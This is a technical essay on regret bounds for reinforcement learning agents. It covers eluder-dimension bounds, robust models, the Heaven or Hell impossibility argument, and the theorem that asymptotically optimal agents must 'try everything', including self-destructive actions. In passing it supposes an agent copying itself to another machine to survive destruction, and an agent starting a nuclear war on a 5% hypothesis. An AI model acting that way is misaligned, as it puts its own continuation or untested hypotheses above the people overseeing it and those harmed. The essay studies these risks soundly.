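The exponent quickly approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. In one dimension, cutting the regret per step to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps. In ten dimensions it takes 10²² times as many, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Ortner and Ryabko's lower bound is only of order √T, so a much better algorithm may exist. For methods that divide the state space into cells, however, *A Tractable Algorithm For Finite-Horizon Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Gampa, Kondamudi and Lakshmanan, 2019) claims a lower bound of order T^(2/3) when the agent acts in episodes of fixed length.

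UCCRL has other limitations. The designer has to supply L, and without it the rate in one dimension worsens to T^(4/5). Nobody knows an efficient way to compute UCCRL's policy. The best average reward must be the same from every starting state, which excludes traps. The smoothness assumption applies to probabilities, so it fails for many smooth processes unless they contain some noise. For example, if each run increased a machine's wear by exactly 0.01, two machines with almost equal wear would move to two different states with certainty, and their transition probabilities would differ by 2, the largest difference possible.

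### Assuming a family of models with few dimensions

An agent can use a family of models in which the same few unknown numbers govern all states, instead of comparing nearby states. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) proves bounds that depend on the size of such a family rather than the number of states.

Their measure of size, the eluder dimension, comes from earlier work by Russo and Van Roy on bandits, which are decision problems without states. A state-action pair depends on a list of other pairs, at precision ε, if any two models in the family that nearly agree on the list (their squared differences add up to at most ε²) also agree to within ε on the new pair. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list in which no pair depends on those before it, at precision ε or some coarser one. It therefore limits how often the agent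 can meet a pair whose outcome its earlier data left uncertain. If the outcome at one pair reveals nothing about the others, the dimension can be as large as the number of pairs. If the outcome is a linear function of p known features, about p well-chosen trials are enough to determine that function, and the dimension is of order p, up to a logarithmic factor.

The algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), begins each episode by drawing one MDP at random from the agent's current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that MDP until the episode ends, then updates the beliefs. Given the data so far, the sampled MDP and the true one have the same probability distribution, so their best attainable values are equal on average. The proof uses this equality where UCRL2's proof uses optimism, to reduce the regret to the gap between what the chosen policy would earn in the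 sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. In a finite MDP, the proof bounds this gap by counting visits to each state-action pair. Here it uses a lemma that bounds the number of steps on which the models that are still plausible disagree by more than ε. This bound is proportional to the eluder dimension.

The regret, averaged over the prior, is of order

√( d_K·d_E·T ),

apart from logarithms and a few factors discussed below. Here d_E is the eluder dimension and d_K the Kolmogorov dimension, which is roughly the number of free parameters in the family.

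For the household robot, suppose the chance that each feature is on at the next step is a linear function of the current values of all 40 features, with separate weights for each of the ten actions. The model then has 40·40·10, or 16,000, unknown weights, compared with 11 trillion state-action pairs. The regret is of order 16,000·√T. Ignoring the other factors, regret per step falls to 0.01 after about 2.6×10¹² steps, which is still some 80,000 years at one step per second. But going from 40 features to 80, which multiplies the number of states by about a trillion, multiplies the number of weights by only 4 and the time by 16.

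The theorem also covers states with continuous coordinates. If the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and costs are quadratic, the regret in n dimensions is of order n²·√T as long as the state stays bounded. In ten dimensions, the factor n² is 100 and the rate is still √T, whereas the rate under Ortner and Ryabko's weaker assumptions is T^(21/22).

These results require episodes with resets and a family that contains the true environment. They also require the future value of a step to depend smoothly on the average next state. A number K measures this dependence and multiplies the regret bound, much as the diameter does for UCRL2. K is finite only if any two actions that lead to the same average state have the same future value. For example, an action that leaves the machine half worn for certain would need the same future value as one that leaves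 it either new or ruined with equal probability.

A small family can still have a high eluder dimension. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives an example with n actions, exactly one of which gives a reward. The eluder dimension is n, while the VC dimension, which governs how many labelled examples a learner needs for prediction, is 1. A learner that only has to predict rewards can guess "no reward" every time and will rarely be wrong, but an agent has to find the one rewarding action, which takes a number of trials proportional to n.

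Bounds of this kind can be proved without a prior. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020) presents an optimistic algorithm, also for the episodic setting, and bounds its worst-case regret in terms of the eluder dimension. For linear transition models, the bound is proportional to the number of parameters, and a lower bound has the same dependence on this number and on T.

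### Low dimension without resets

Kosoy carried Osband and Van Roy's result over to a single run without resets. The agent divides its run into artificial episodes and draws a new MDP at the start of each, while the environment simply continues. An episode may leave the agent in a poor position, but if there are no traps, the damage is at most the bias span. As γ approaches 1, the discounted regret, averaged over the prior, is at most a constant times

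τ · D_loc · √( (D_MB + 1) · D_RVO · (1−γ) · log(1/(1−γ)) ).

τ is the largest bias span of any environment in the family and takes the place of K. D_RVO is a variant of the eluder dimension, and D_MB plays the part of the Kolmogorov dimension. D_loc, the local dimension, counts how many independent probability distributions over next states the family allows for a single state-action pair. The number of states must be finite but does not appear in the bound.

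The condition on traps is stricter than in Kosoy's earlier results, which required only that the agent can always avoid losing long-term value on average. Here, losing any long-term value must be impossible, even through bad luck.

A large local dimension can also make the bound too weak to be useful. When 40 features change at once, there may be a trillion independent distributions over the next state, even if a simple rule governs each feature. Kosoy noticed this problem in models made of many cells and avoided it by replacing each time step with a series of smaller steps, each of which determines the next value of one cell. The new MDP describes the same process but has a small local dimension.

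An earlier bound of Kosoy's, for deterministic environments, also depends on the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty about which environment it is in. The proof shows that PSRL can have high regret in an episode only if it also learns a lot about the environment, and the entropy limits how much it can learn in total. A prior over infinitely many environments can still have low entropy if it favours simple ones. The other quantity in the bound is the prediction dimension, an analogue of the eluder dimension for exact predictions.

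An environment might consist of 40 lamps in a ring. Whether a lamp is on at the next step depends on its own state, the states of its two neighbours and which of ten actions the agent takes. The same unknown rule holds for every lamp. The reward is the average over all lamps of some function of the same three states. Kosoy shows that the prediction dimension of such a family is at most 2³·(10+1) = 88. This limit holds for a ring of any size, because observing one lamp gives evidence about all the others. However, the agent must see every lamp, which Kosoy considers less realistic than the local rule. Without resets, the regret bound is of order (1−γ)^(1/3), compared with (1−γ)^(1/2) in the dimensional bound. For a planning horizon of a million steps, ignoring all other factors, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

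### Mapping histories to a few agent states

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) makes no assumption about how the environment works, so the next observation may depend on the entire history. The designer gives the agent a rule for updating a small internal state after each observation, and this rule sorts all histories into S agent states. Unlike the algorithms that choose among candidate representations, this agent does not need its states to form an exact MDP, but it can't change its update rule.

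The agent uses an optimistic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table with one estimated value for each agent state and action and updates one entry at every step. The agent's planning horizon grows as the fifth root of the time elapsed.

The regret bound uses two new quantities. The distortion Δ measures how much the map throws away. It is the largest difference in the optimal value of an action between two histories that lead to the same agent state, taken over all sufficiently long planning horizons. The averaging time of a policy is the smallest τ such that, from every history and for every T, the policy's expected average reward over the next T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. With τ the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the agent state, the regret against the best policy of any kind is at most

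( 120·√( SA·log(2T²) ) + 5τ ) · T^(4/5) + 4Δ·T

plus terms that grow more slowly. The environment's own number of states does not appear. The second term grows linearly, so the agent may fall short of the best policy by up to 4Δ per step forever. Some loss is unavoidable, since in certain environments even the best policy based on the agent state falls short by Δ.

Distortion is a difference in total reward, so the guarantee is useful only when the map is very good. Suppose the map merges the sound and worn machine into a single state. The value of running the machine differs by about 1.42 between the two conditions, so 4Δ is about 5.7, which is useless as a bound because an agent can lose at most 1 per step. Yet an agent using this map can earn 0.67 per step, only 0.24 below the best possible, by servicing the machine at random on about one step in six.

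Even with no distortion, the bound takes a very long time to become informative. For the machine with its two states visible, it falls below T only after about 4×10¹⁶ steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds tend to be very weak and rarely predict performance accurately, and they offer theirs as a guide to how performance depends on the agent's design.

One of their simulations shows that an agent can still improve with a crude map. The agent runs a service station where each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service costs \$0.50 per step and slow service is free, but the chance of a new customer depends on the longest of the last twelve service times. The agent state records only whether a customer is present. The agent still learned to earn more than it would by always choosing slow service. Two simpler agents, one estimating the arrival rate and the other the effect of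 slightly more fast service, never left the slow mode. The successful agent used gentler schedules than the theorem covers, and it took far longer to improve with the theorem's schedules.

Dong and colleagues describe their agent as able to operate with some competence in any environment, but traps weaken this claim considerably. If the machine can be permanently wrecked, every policy earns 0 after a history in which that has happened. A policy that earns 0.9 per step from the start then has an infinite averaging time, because its average reward starting from a wrecked machine never approaches 0.9. In this environment, only policies with a long-run average reward of 0 have a finite averaging time. The theorem still applies, but it guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as those policies.

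### Models that are only approximately true

Kosoy's argument for finite MDPs over learned features relies on algorithms that can work with approximate models. This leaves open what an agent can guarantee when none of its models is exactly right.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) start from the same difficulty. An exact Markov description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, and the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. Some earlier theories allow for an inexact model by adding a linear term to the regret, such as the distortion term in Dong and colleagues' bound. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires the model to be a good approximation in every state, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions.

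A robust model can leave parts of the environment's behavior unspecified. For each decision, it gives a set of probability distributions over what the agent may observe. The actual distribution may be any in the set, may differ each time, and may depend on the agent's past actions. A driving agent could use such a model for other drivers, whose habits it can predict only in part.

The benchmark for the agent's performance is the model's maximin value, the most that any decision can guarantee if the environment always makes the worst choice the model allows. For example, a model of the machine might put the probability of wear per run between 0.05 and 0.2. In the worst case it is always 0.2, and the familiar policy earns about 0.83 per step over a long episode. An agent with low regret will earn about that much or more, even if the true probability varies unpredictably. If the probability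 is always 0.1, the best policy earns 0.91, but the agent is still only guaranteed about 0.83. When several models in the class are true, the agent is guaranteed roughly the highest of their maximin values, so a more precise true model improves the guarantee.

Comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight would be more demanding, but in some robust MDPs, regret against that policy is known to grow at least exponentially with the length of the episode.

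In each round, the algorithm estimates the outcome of every decision, then picks decisions that either yield high reward or help distinguish the models. The estimates come from a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the estimates keep falling outside the set of distributions that the model allows, and one further bettor profits if the estimates keep overstating the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. This prevents any bettor from winning indefinitely, which limits the total error of the estimates. With a million models and a 5% chance of failure, the limit on the accumulated squared error is about 17.5, no matter how many rounds follow.

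For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, the regret is of order

H · √( S³·A·T ),

apart from logarithms. (The rewards must be scaled so that, under at least one behaviour the model allows, the expected reward for the rest of an episode never exceeds 1.) The best earlier rate in T was T^(2/3). The S³ makes this result as useless for the household robot as the classical bounds. But in a second setting, where the unknown quantities enter the models linearly, the regret grows with the dimension of the class and does not depend on the number of actions or observations.

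Appel and Kosoy also give a general test for whether an agent can learn a class of robust models, meaning that its regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. The test is based on how much an agent must lose per round while its decisions reveal almost nothing about which models are wrong. If this loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of the amount revealed, and the agent can keep its estimation errors sublinear, it can learn the class. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every such power, no algorithm can learn the class. The test does not depend on the number of states, so it applies to classes of any size.

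The robust MDP result still relies on episodes with resets, so it does not deal with irreversible mistakes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T in robust MDPs is an open question.

### What the finite-state method contributes

Cohen maintained that the finite-state method mainly saves an agent from evaluating the same plan twice, even when the agent learns its own map from histories to states.

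Kosoy's answer was that a structured prior lets an agent learn about states it has never visited, and the bounds in terms of dimension support this. The household robot with linear dynamics has to learn 16,000 numbers instead of facts about 11 trillion state-action pairs. This reduces the experience it needs, which is a separate problem from storing the values of plans. These results use little of the finite-state theory beyond its method of proof, in which the agent plans with a model that fits the data and the regret comes from the model's errors.

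The theorems give less of an answer to Cohen's argument, which was about computation. PSRL assumes a planner that can solve each sampled MDP, which for the household robot has a trillion states. UCCRL has no efficient planner, and Appel and Kosoy set efficiency aside. Dong and colleagues' agent needs little computation to choose actions, because it looks them up in a table, but its designer must supply a map from histories to states that loses almost nothing of value.

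## Irreversible actions and the agent that must try everything

Nearly all the bounds so far, whether for six states or infinitely many, assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Kosoy shows that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when traps are possible, so this assumption needs a replacement. The proof takes only a few lines and uses two environments and a single choice.

### Heaven or Hell

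An agent must choose between two levers. In environment A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step, whatever the agent does next, while the right lever gives a reward of 0 forever. In environment B, the levers are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*.

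Let p be the probability that the agent pulls the left lever. This number is the same in both environments, because the agent has the same information in both. A policy that knows the environment earns T over T steps, so

regret in A = (1 − p)·T and regret in B = p·T.

The two regrets sum to T for every value of p, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of T/2 in both environments, and no other rule has a better worst case.

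The proof holds even if the agent has unlimited memory and computing power. It uses the same two environments for every T, and regret per step stays at one half, whereas in the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues an adversary builds a harder MDP for each T and regret per step still goes to zero. On Kosoy's discounted scale the two regrets sum to 1 for every γ, so they can't both vanish as the agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1.

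Partial evidence lowers the regret but leaves it linear. If a light above the levers points to the better one with probability 0.9, an agent that follows the light has a regret of 0.1·T in each environment.

One might hope that a safe option would rescue the agent. Plaut and colleagues therefore add a third action, which keeps the agent in front of the levers and pays 0. It is always safe, and the agent may know this from the start. While the agent uses it, however, both environments look the same. Let q_L be the probability that the first lever it pulls within T steps is the left one, q_R the same for the right one, and q_0 the probability that it pulls neither. Then

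regret in A ≥ (1 − q_L)·T and regret in B ≥ (1 − q_R)·T.

Since the three probabilities sum to 1, the two regrets sum to at least (1 + q_0)·T, so one of them is again at least T/2. Caution makes this worse, since an agent that always plays safe has a regret of T in both environments.

A safe action doesn't solve the problem by itself, but it can if the agent learns about the dangerous actions while taking it. Suppose the light comes on at every step and is right with probability 0.9, independently each time. An agent that watches it for 28 steps and then follows the majority chooses wrongly less than once in a million cases. Over a million steps, its regret is below 30.

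This matters for work on constrained MDPs, where the agent has to collect reward without breaking a separate safety constraint. Some researchers give the agent a safe policy to start with. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the two papers they cite for this approach, the agent is also reset periodically, and the known policy must satisfy the constraint by some margin. That margin lets the agent try small departures from the policy. Other researchers tell the agent in advance exactly which actions are unsafe, which assumes that somebody has already worked this out.

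### Definitions that forgive ruin

A positive result can be obtained without help or prior knowledge by changing how regret treats earlier damage. One way is to reset the environment periodically. If Heaven or Hell restarts every 100 steps and the levers keep their places, an agent that pulls the wrong lever loses 100 in that episode and pulls the right one in every later episode. Its regret is at most 100 for any T.

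Another approach leaves the environment alone and compares the two policies in the agent's own states. Write s_t for the agent's state at step t, s*_t for the state the reference policy would have reached by then, a_t for the agent's action and π* for the reference policy. Ordinary regret is

E[ Σ r(s*_t, π*(s*_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t) ],

while the forgiving version is

E[ Σ r(s_t, π*(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t) ].

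The only change is that s_t replaces s*_t. An agent that pulls the wrong lever incurs a forgiving regret of 1 at that step. Afterwards the reference policy must also act in hell, where it too earns 0. After a million steps, the agent's ordinary regret is 1,000,000 and its forgiving regret is still 1. Researchers often define forgiving regret with long-term values instead of single rewards, but they scale the values so that one error still adds at most 1. Plaut and colleagues reject this definition for dangerous settings because it would count an agent that destroys itself immediately as a success.

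Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, took the same approach for agents in very general environments. Let V*(h) be the highest discounted reward that any policy can expect after the history h, and V(h) what the agent's own policy can expect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

in every environment of the class, where h is the agent's actual history as it grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

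Neither definition accounts for whether the agent could have had a better history. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there. They regard this as unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments and say that PAC ("probably approximately correct") algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs have the same flaw. Such algorithms limit, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts clearly worse than it could from its current state.

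### Whether deviation regret belongs with them

The deviation regret of Elelimy and colleagues also starts from the histories that the agent has actually reached. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's choice of policy, such as "always use policy π instead". At each step t, the measure compares what the agent would earn over the next H steps with the deviation and without it, discounting rewards from step t onwards. Deviation regret is the average of these differences:

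(1/T) · Σ over t of ( E[return from h_t with the deviation] − E[return from h_t without it] ),

where h_t is the agent's history at step t. They call an agent hindsight rational if this average goes to zero, or below, for every deviation in a chosen set.

Suppose an agent in Heaven or Hell pulls the wrong lever, the discount factor is 0.99, and the deviation is "pull the other lever". The first comparison gives a loss of nearly 100, because it includes the future rewards the agent has thrown away. Every later comparison starts in hell and gives a loss of zero. After a million steps the average loss is about 0.0001, so the ruined agent passes. By its formula, then, deviation regret is one of the measures an agent can pass despite an early irreversible mistake. It can be weaker than asymptotic optimality, because the chosen deviations need not include the optimal policy.

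Elelimy and colleagues don't claim that low deviation regret guarantees safety. They distinguish it from policy regret, which accounts for how a deviation changes the situations the agent meets. They also concede that deviation regret can't rank agents, since two agents reach different histories and their regrets concern different situations. An agent in heaven and an agent in hell can both have a deviation regret near zero, so the measure gives no reason to prefer either.

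Elelimy and colleagues start from an argument close to Cohen's objection. They argue that an agent can't estimate what it would have earned by living differently, because nobody can return to an earlier state of the real world. Unlike Cohen, they keep a form of regret, but they drop the comparison with the life the agent might have had and ask only whether the agent adapts well to the situations it meets. That is a sensible question about learning, but answering it doesn't show whether the agent avoided ruin.

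### How hard asymptotic optimality is

Asymptotic optimality is hard to achieve in the class of all computable environments, even though it does not penalize an agent for ruinous mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy achieves the strong version in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function.

In the proof, the action "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop taking long runs of "down", because each such run lowers its value. A second environment is the same up to that point, but afterwards an unbroken run of "down" that covers a quarter of the agent's discounted future (about 29 steps when γ is 0.99) makes "down" give a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it receives the same rewards in both environments. In the second, it keeps receiving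 ½ when it could still achieve a value of at least ¾.

The weak version is possible for deterministic environments and a fixed γ. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, it also has a probability of 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. No computer can run this agent exactly. If the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, even the weak version can become impossible, because the agent would have to explore for stretches as long as its whole past.

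*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) avoids the result for deterministic policies by letting the agent choose at random. A random policy can explore less and less often without ever stopping. The paper's agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance events, as long as its planning horizon stays bounded.

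### The agent that tries everything

The same three researchers then showed a drawback of such a guarantee. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make it happen or lose access to it. The result holds if the guarantee of optimality covers all computable environments and the true environment satisfies one assumption.

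Under the No Heaven assumption, the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below some bound less than 1. The agent may still receive the highest reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its planning horizon. The familiar machine satisfies this assumption because it gives at most about 0.91 reward per step. The heaven behind the lever violates it by giving a reward of 1 forever, but would satisfy it if the reward were 0.9.

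"Losing access" also has an exact meaning. An event is accessible infinitely often if a situation that a computer can recognise comes up infinitely often and, each time, following a computable policy for k steps would bring about the event with probability greater than ε. The policy, k and ε must stay the same each time, with ε above 0. If no such policy, k and ε exist, the event has become inaccessible.

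The main step of the proof is a lemma that Cohen and colleagues call "Try Everything". Suppose the machine has an unmarked lever. Each pull earns a reward of 0 for that step and has a one in a thousand chance of permanently wrecking the machine, so the best policy never pulls it. Now suppose an asymptotically optimal agent pulls it 499 times and then stops.

Suppose a second environment behaves exactly like the true one until the 500th pull and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A computer can simulate this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. If the agent stops after 499 pulls, its experience has the same probabilities in both environments, and by the No Heaven assumption its value stays below 1 by some margin. In the second environment, however, it could get a value of 1 at any moment by pulling the lever once more. The gap between the best value and the agent's value never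 closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore pull a 500th time, and the same argument applies to the 501st.

For plans with several steps, the proof is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the agent carries out the first m−1 steps of a plan infinitely often but completes all m steps only n times. Then it is infinitely often one step away from completing the plan for the (n+1)th time, and in some computable environment that completion gives access to heaven. So the agent has to carry out every computable plan, of any length, infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

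The theorem holds because, if an event stays accessible, the agent will infinitely often carry out the plan that can cause it. Each separate attempt multiplies the chance that the event has still not happened by at most 1 − ε, so that chance goes to zero. After 10,000 pulls of the lever, the chance that the machine is still intact is about 1 in 22,000.

A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires the dangerous opportunity to come up in a positive share of all steps, not just infinitely often. Under that condition, the agent is certain to try the plan again and again.

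The paper's title refers to the case where the event is "the agent gets destroyed". If the event happens, curiosity has killed the agent. If the event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. They compare this to a mental hospital that keeps pens from patients because a pen gives a person the means to do so.

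The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined. It could mean never receiving reward again, but an agent in that position might first have set up a copy of itself on another machine, and then it is unclear whether it has been destroyed. Since the theorem holds for every event, readers can supply their own definition.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump, but he never did, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

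The theorem covers the three best-known agents with such guarantees:

- Thompson sampling carries PSRL's random draws over to general environments and acts on each draw for longer and longer stretches of time.
- BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time.
- Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and is more likely to take a step of one the more it expects to learn from it.

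Cohen and colleagues add that all three try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails. An agent that knew it would receive the highest reward forever could stop exploring, but these three would keep exploring.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns an infinite future and gives no time scale. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, or about 14 times in its first million steps and 21 times in its first billion. If each exploration destroyed the agent with probability 0.001, the chance of destruction would be about 2% within a billion steps and would reach one half only after about 10³⁰¹ steps. An agent that is certain to be destroyed eventually may therefore still last longer than people need it. The 1/t schedule is too sparse for some computable environments, however, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore in a more elaborate way.

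An agent that must try everything may not last long in a more dangerous environment. Cohen and colleagues ran the three agents on 10×10 grids where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. All three explored until they fell into traps, and they did worse than Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The grids were small and had many traps, so the experiment illustrates how exploration ruins an agent but can't show how long one would survive elsewhere.

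"Incapacitated" is also a stronger word than the mathematics supports. Suppose the lever is the only danger to the machine, and engineers keep improving a guard over it, so that the chance of a pull wrecking the machine halves every year. The chance never reaches zero but eventually falls below any fixed ε. Wrecking the machine then becomes inaccessible by the definition, although the agent has lost nothing it could want. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated. They make the claim only for advanced agents in the real world, where almost any tool can do damage. The claim seems reasonable if an agent can't harm itself because it has lost its tools, but it fits badly if other people have made the tools safer.

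The theorem also applies only to agents whose guarantee covers every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to any agent that can't exclude any computable environment in advance, which is slightly too broad. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Hutter, excludes no computable environment. It gives each one some probability and maximises its expected reward, but it isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. AIXI can ignore the world where the 500th pull opens heaven because it gives that world such a low probability.

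Cohen and colleagues work through a small example of such an agent. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never gives 1. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to the second action never giving 1, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once and then returning to the first unless the second gives 1 has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it never gives 1 rises to 102/103. From then on, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up. This is reasonable given the agent's beliefs, but if the second action starts to give 1 at step 500, the agent gets only half of the available reward from then on.

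Another way to avoid having to try everything is to exclude some environments from consideration. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality for agents that consider only a finite or compact class of environments (a compact class may be infinite, but a finite number of its members can approximate all the others). For deterministic environments, it also bounds the number of steps on which the agent's value falls short of optimal by more than a given amount. The "Try Everything" argument doesn't apply to these agents because it needs a new environment for each further attempt. If an agent considers a thousand deterministic environments, for example, observations can rule out at most 999 of them, after which the agent has nothing left to learn.

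This means disaster is no longer certain, but it is still a danger. The Heaven or Hell class contains only two environments, and its regret is still T/2. An optimistic agent is especially at risk because it may pull a lever that leads to heaven in a single candidate environment, even if the lever leads to hell in all the others.

### Whether the ergodicity assumption misled the field

Cohen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning's assumption of ergodic environments "may have led us entirely astray" in the search for safe and effective ways to explore dangerous ones. (By "ergodic" they mean what the regret literature calls communicating.) A false simplifying assumption often does little harm. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise, for instance, may do only slightly worse on real noise. But an algorithm designed for ergodic environments can fail catastrophically in a real one,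 because the assumption excludes catastrophes. They also doubt that progress will remove the problem, since their theorem covers very general environments and not just small models.

UCRL2's optimism strongly favours actions it has never tried. Its regret bound depends on this exploration, which is efficient when mistakes do little harm but dangerous otherwise. Plaut and colleagues argue that algorithms that try every behaviour may suit mainly simulations, where no real rewards are at stake.

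Still, the theorem applies to agents required to be optimal in every computable environment, so it can't show by itself that researchers were wrong to study a narrower case. Cohen and colleagues grant that the assumption has led to useful designs. They even say their result justifies the assumption in one sense, by showing how little a learner can hope for without it.

The best answer to Cohen and colleagues' charge is that people can make an environment nearly ergodic instead of assuming that it already is. Their own example is of parents who arrange a child's surroundings so that she may break an arm but not her neck, and can explore freely within those limits. Engineers can do much the same with a simulator or a fenced-off workshop, where the agent can repair its mistakes and the bounds for communicating MDPs indicate how much experience it needs. On this view, the theory describes a training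 environment rather than the open world. Kosoy's sanity test amounts to a trial in such an environment.

This answer covers only learning inside the fence. When the child leaves home, she has to judge which untried things are too dangerous to try, and the bounds don't limit her errors in that judgment. The two-lever proof then applies again. If nothing in the training ground helps the agent tell environment A from environment B, it reaches the levers knowing no more about which environment it is in than before, and in one of the two its regret from there on is at least half the remaining time.

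## Judging the agent against its own prior

In the Heaven or Hell example, no agent can have low regret in both environments. Kosoy, replying to Cohen, requires only that regret be low on average over the agent's prior. An agent judged this way can do well even if some actions are irreversible, but it needs enough recoverable actions to learn which irreversible ones are good before it takes any of them.

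### Bayesian regret and learnability

Let ζ(μ) be the probability that the agent's prior gives to environment μ. Let V*(μ) be the highest discounted reward that any policy can expect in μ, and V(π,μ) what policy π can expect there, both on the scale from 0 to 1. The Bayesian regret of π is

Σ over μ of ζ(μ) · ( V*(μ) − V(π,μ) ).

A prior is learnable if Bayesian regret can go to zero as γ approaches 1. The agent may use a different policy for each γ, and this freedom matters. Take the two levers again, with the light that is right with probability 0.9 at each step. An agent that watches for a fixed number of steps has a fixed chance p of pulling the wrong lever, so its regret over T steps is at least pT. If the agent watches for longer the further ahead it plans, p shrinks towards zero, and so does its discounted regret. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*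 calls this non-anytime learnability. (Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, like the robust models of Appel and Kosoy.)

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that if an agent gives positive prior probability to each environment in a countable list, its Bayesian regret goes to zero exactly when its regret goes to zero in every environment on the list. For example, if an environment has a prior probability of 0.001 and regret there stays at 0.5, the average stays at 0.0005 or more. So a subjective bound avoids the two-lever proof only if the prior leaves out one of the two environments, or if the designer accepts a bound that approaches a small positive number instead of zero.

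Some large classes are learnable, including all bandits and all environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Kosoy's sanity test uses classes of this kind. For example, suppose a bird has two levers that release seeds with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. It tries each lever once and from then on uses the one with the better average. With probability 0.1, the better lever fails on its only trial while the other releases a seed, and the bird never goes back. It then loses 0.3 per step on average for life. Its expected regret per step therefore stays at 0.03 or more however far ahead it plans, so an algorithm that behaves this way fails the test.

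In a comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. She expects this to hold even for deep learning, although nobody can yet describe the right prior. Without the restriction to natural priors, every agent would pass this test, because the designer could pick a prior afterwards to suit the agent. For example, an agent that always pulls the left lever has no regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the left lever being good.

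### Being 90% sure with no way to test

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to environment A, where the left lever leads to heaven, and 0.1 to environment B, where the right one does. It has no way to test. If it pulls the left lever with probability p, its Bayesian regret is

0.9·(1 − p) + 0.1·p = 0.9 − 0.8p.

This is smallest when p is 1, so the best the agent can do is pull the left lever, and it still loses 10% of the attainable value on average. The formula doesn't contain γ, so making the agent more patient doesn't reduce the loss, and the prior is unlearnable. Kosoy says that priors with traps are generally unlearnable. The prior only needs to include two environments that look the same until the agent takes an action that is ruinous in one and necessary in the other.

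PSRL does worse than always pulling the left lever. Because it acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, it pulls the right lever one time in ten and has a Bayesian regret of 0.18. When there are no traps, an agent loses little reward by acting on an unlikely hypothesis to test it. In a discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, another researcher objected that an agent of this kind with a 5% credence that nuclear war is beneficial would have a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period. Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard that hypothesis before acting on it, but had no proof.

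If the agent can spend one step, earning 0, to read a booklet that identifies the good lever, its Bayesian regret becomes 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99 and 0.0001 when γ is 0.9999. Reading beats guessing when γ exceeds 0.9, meaning the agent plans more than ten steps ahead. The agent starts with the same uncertainty as before, but it can now safely observe something that differs between the two environments.

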